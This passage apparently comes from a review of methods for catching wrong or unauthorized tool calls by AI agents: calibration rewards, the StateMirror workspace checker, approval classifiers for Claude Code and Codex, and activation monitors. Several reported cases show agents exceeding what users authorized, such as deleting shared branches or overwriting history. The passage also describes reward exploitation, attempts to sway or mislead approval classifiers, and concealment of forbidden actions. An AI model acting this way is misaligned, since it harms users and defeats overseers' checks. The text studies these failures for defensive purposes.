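Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using Python made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The model may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

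This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each type of tool was used with a different type of question, and the two trained models used different training methods. A better test would give a model the same questions with each tool. The model was also less confident only in relative terms, since it still stated a confidence of almost 0.9 on mathematics problems that it got wrong when using Python.

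To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence q:

correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

With β₁ and β₂ both set to 1, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 1.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂). When the constants are equal, q = p, so the best confidence to state is the actual probability of being right.

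A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. Under an earlier reward, right and wrong answers both earned 0 if the model stated no confidence in them. With that reward, Qwen2.5-3B became much better calibrated on Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell to 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training. Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

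These are the results on HotpotQA, with ordinary search training before each arrow and the new reward after it:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% → 29.2% | 0.699 → 0.286 | 0.599 → 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% → 56.8% | 0.424 → 0.326 | 0.551 → 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.6% → 45.9% | 0.408 → 0.269 | 0.671 → 0.740 |

The calibration gains look larger than they are because Xuan and colleagues compared the new reward with a weak alternative. They used a correction of fixed strength, which barely changed the calibration error, instead of fitting the correction to past results. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, since no such correction could produce it. With the Python interpreter, training lowered the calibration error on AIME 2024 from 0.692 to 0.573, which is still far too high for an agent to rely on the model's confidence.

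All of these figures concern the final answer. A search call can be correct even when the final answer is wrong, and the agent states its confidence only after the search has run. The scores therefore can't be used to decide whether to run a call. The entropy measures in *Tools in the Loop* (2025) have the same limitation, because they combine the uncertainty of the model and the tool into one figure for the final answer.

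A developer could ask the model whether each call is correct before running it, as Ye and colleagues did. Answering takes further computation, so the model might detect a mistake that left no trace in its hidden states when it wrote the call. A probe, however, might detect uncertainty that the model doesn't express in its answer. Ye and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.68 by asking the model, which suggests that it often fails to detect its mistakes.

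### Checking a call against the environment

A program can catch some errors without estimating a probability, by looking up whether the call could work. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which often try to open missing files or import missing code. *StateMirror* calls these errors "hallucinated tool use", a narrower use of the term than in the probe studies because it covers only calls that can't run as intended.

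StateMirror checks each proposed action in four steps:

1. It converts the action into a standard form, which includes the working directory and the code of any Python script that the action would run.
2. It lists the conditions that the action depends on. For the line `from dvc import DVC`, a package named `dvc` must exist, and it must define something called `DVC`.
3. It checks each condition in the agent's actual workspace, without running the action or changing anything. In this example, the package exists but doesn't define `DVC`.
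4. If a condition is false, it reports which one. The software can then block the action and ask the agent for another.

If StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the action pass.

Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and found at least one hallucinated call in 43.9% of them. The share was 46.6% for runs that failed and 32.3% for runs that solved the task. Length probably explains much of this difference, because failed runs had about 30 calls on average and successful ones 16. The error rate per call was 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. About four fifths of the runs had failed, so the overall share would be lower for a more successful agent.

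Shan and colleagues tested detection on 2,508 calls from failed runs, of which 1,401 were hallucinated:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72% | 94% | 0.0015 seconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 53% | 69% | 17.7 seconds |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 45% | 77% | 16.8 seconds |

StateMirror uses no language model, so it consumes no tokens. The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage because they got only a condensed description of the workspace and couldn't look up files.

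More than half of the test calls were hallucinated, which makes high precision easier to reach than in ordinary use. A live test with SWE-agent is therefore more convincing. StateMirror flagged 50 of the 3,829 actions it checked, and 46 of those 50 failed when the agent ran them. But recall was only 53% on hallucinated calls from successful runs. Many of those errors arose only while code was running, or involved temporary files the code had created.

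Shan and colleagues then continued 79 runs from the point of a warning, once with StateMirror blocking faulty actions and once without. Blocking saved 15.8% of the agent's time and 11.8% of its tokens, but the agent solved 48 tasks either way, probably because most of the blocked actions would have produced an error message and done no damage.

A probe can't replace this kind of check. The activations reflect only the text the model has read and written, so they can't reveal that another program has just deleted a file. At most, they might show that the model is guessing a path. StateMirror misses calls that can run but shouldn't. The program and the directory in `rm -rf /` both exist, so the command would pass a check of these conditions. The tennis lookup with the wrong Williams sister would pass for the same reason. Catching these errors requires information about what the user wanted.

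### A second model that approves actions

A second language model can compare an action with the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that does this. Edits inside the project and tools that only read data run without review. A language model classifier reviews all other actions. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

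The classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. These are the error rates:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
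| Number of actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Whole procedure | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as giving more permission than they did. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

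If errors are independent, 92% of runs with 20 harmless actions would finish without an interruption at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Almost none would at the 34% rate of the probes that Yeats and colleagues tested on 70B models. But the approval step is meant to catch dangerous or unauthorized actions, so it would normally let a harmless lookup with the wrong name pass. A probe trained on reference calls should flag that lookup, because its labels don't depend on how much harm an error does.

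*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

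The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers had misled it into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security. The two companies' error rates aren't comparable because each used its own test cases.

Human approval may be a worse safeguard than either system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% refused.

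These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Still, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and the experiment makes asking the user look much less attractive. If the user catches 13.6% of wrong calls and the penalty for asking is 0.1, asking about a high-risk call with a 0.5 probability of being correct has an expected payoff of about −3.5. This is slightly better than running the call without asking (−4) and far worse than holding it back (0).

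Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of the attacks on three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the approval step helps, because the company's latest models resisted 99.9% of the attacks even without it.

When an agent tries to cancel a job, the approval step in Claude Code can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up, because the step ignores tool results. A check of the environment would show whether the job exists, and a probe might detect that the model was guessing. Neither would establish that the user had agreed to the cancellation, which is what the approval step is meant to check.

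### Anthropic's monitors of internal activity

Anthropic also has access to its models' activations. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, now focuses more on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

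The team expects to need such monitors more as models improve, because more of a model's thinking may not appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads only text would have less evidence to use.

The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour, such as an agent trying to cover up a forbidden action. This differs from catching a mistake like a wrong date in a weather request, for which a developer can collect thousands of labelled examples, so a monitor could do well at one and badly at the other.
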